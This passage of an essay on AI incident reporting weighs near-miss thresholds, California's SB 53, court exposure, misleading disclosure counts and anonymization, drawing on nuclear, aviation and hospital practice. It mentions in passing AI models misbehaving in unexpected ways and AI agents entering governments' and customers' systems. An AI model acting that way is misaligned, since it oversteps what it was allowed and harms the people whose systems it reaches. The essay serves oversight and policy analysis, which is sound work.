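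One objection is that nobody can define an AI near miss well enough to compare reports from different companies. The wiki episode supports this, since OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether it was worth reporting. Nuclear plants accept unclear cases and sort them afterwards. That works inside one company, but across a whole industry it would leave a government office sorting every company's ambiguous reports. A shared system would probably need a higher threshold than the internal systems that feed it, just as the NRC's threshold is higher than the plants' own.

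Companies also worry that reports will end up in court, and the subpoena from Alabama gives them reason to. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from California's public records law, and the state is to publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. The exemption covers reports of serious incidents sent to the state, but not a researcher's note in an internal tracker, which a court could still demand.

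Published counts would mislead for the same reason they do in hospitals and at nuclear plants. OpenAI warns that its six reports are not evidence of how often models misbehave, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). A rival that published none would look safer if companies were compared by their counts. NDTV reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public, so the number a company discloses may depend mostly on how hard outsiders look for incidents.

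Reports from AI companies would be harder to anonymize than reports from pilots. When NASA removes a pilot's name, thousands of pilots could have written the report. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so a description detailed enough to be useful to engineers elsewhere would often identify the company it came from. A detailed account of how a safeguard failed could also help someone defeat the same safeguard at another company. INPO had a similar problem with about a hundred reactors and limited who could read the reports, which also kept the public out. The AI companies could do the same, but the governments and customers whose systems their agents have entered would then have to rely on the companies to tell them.
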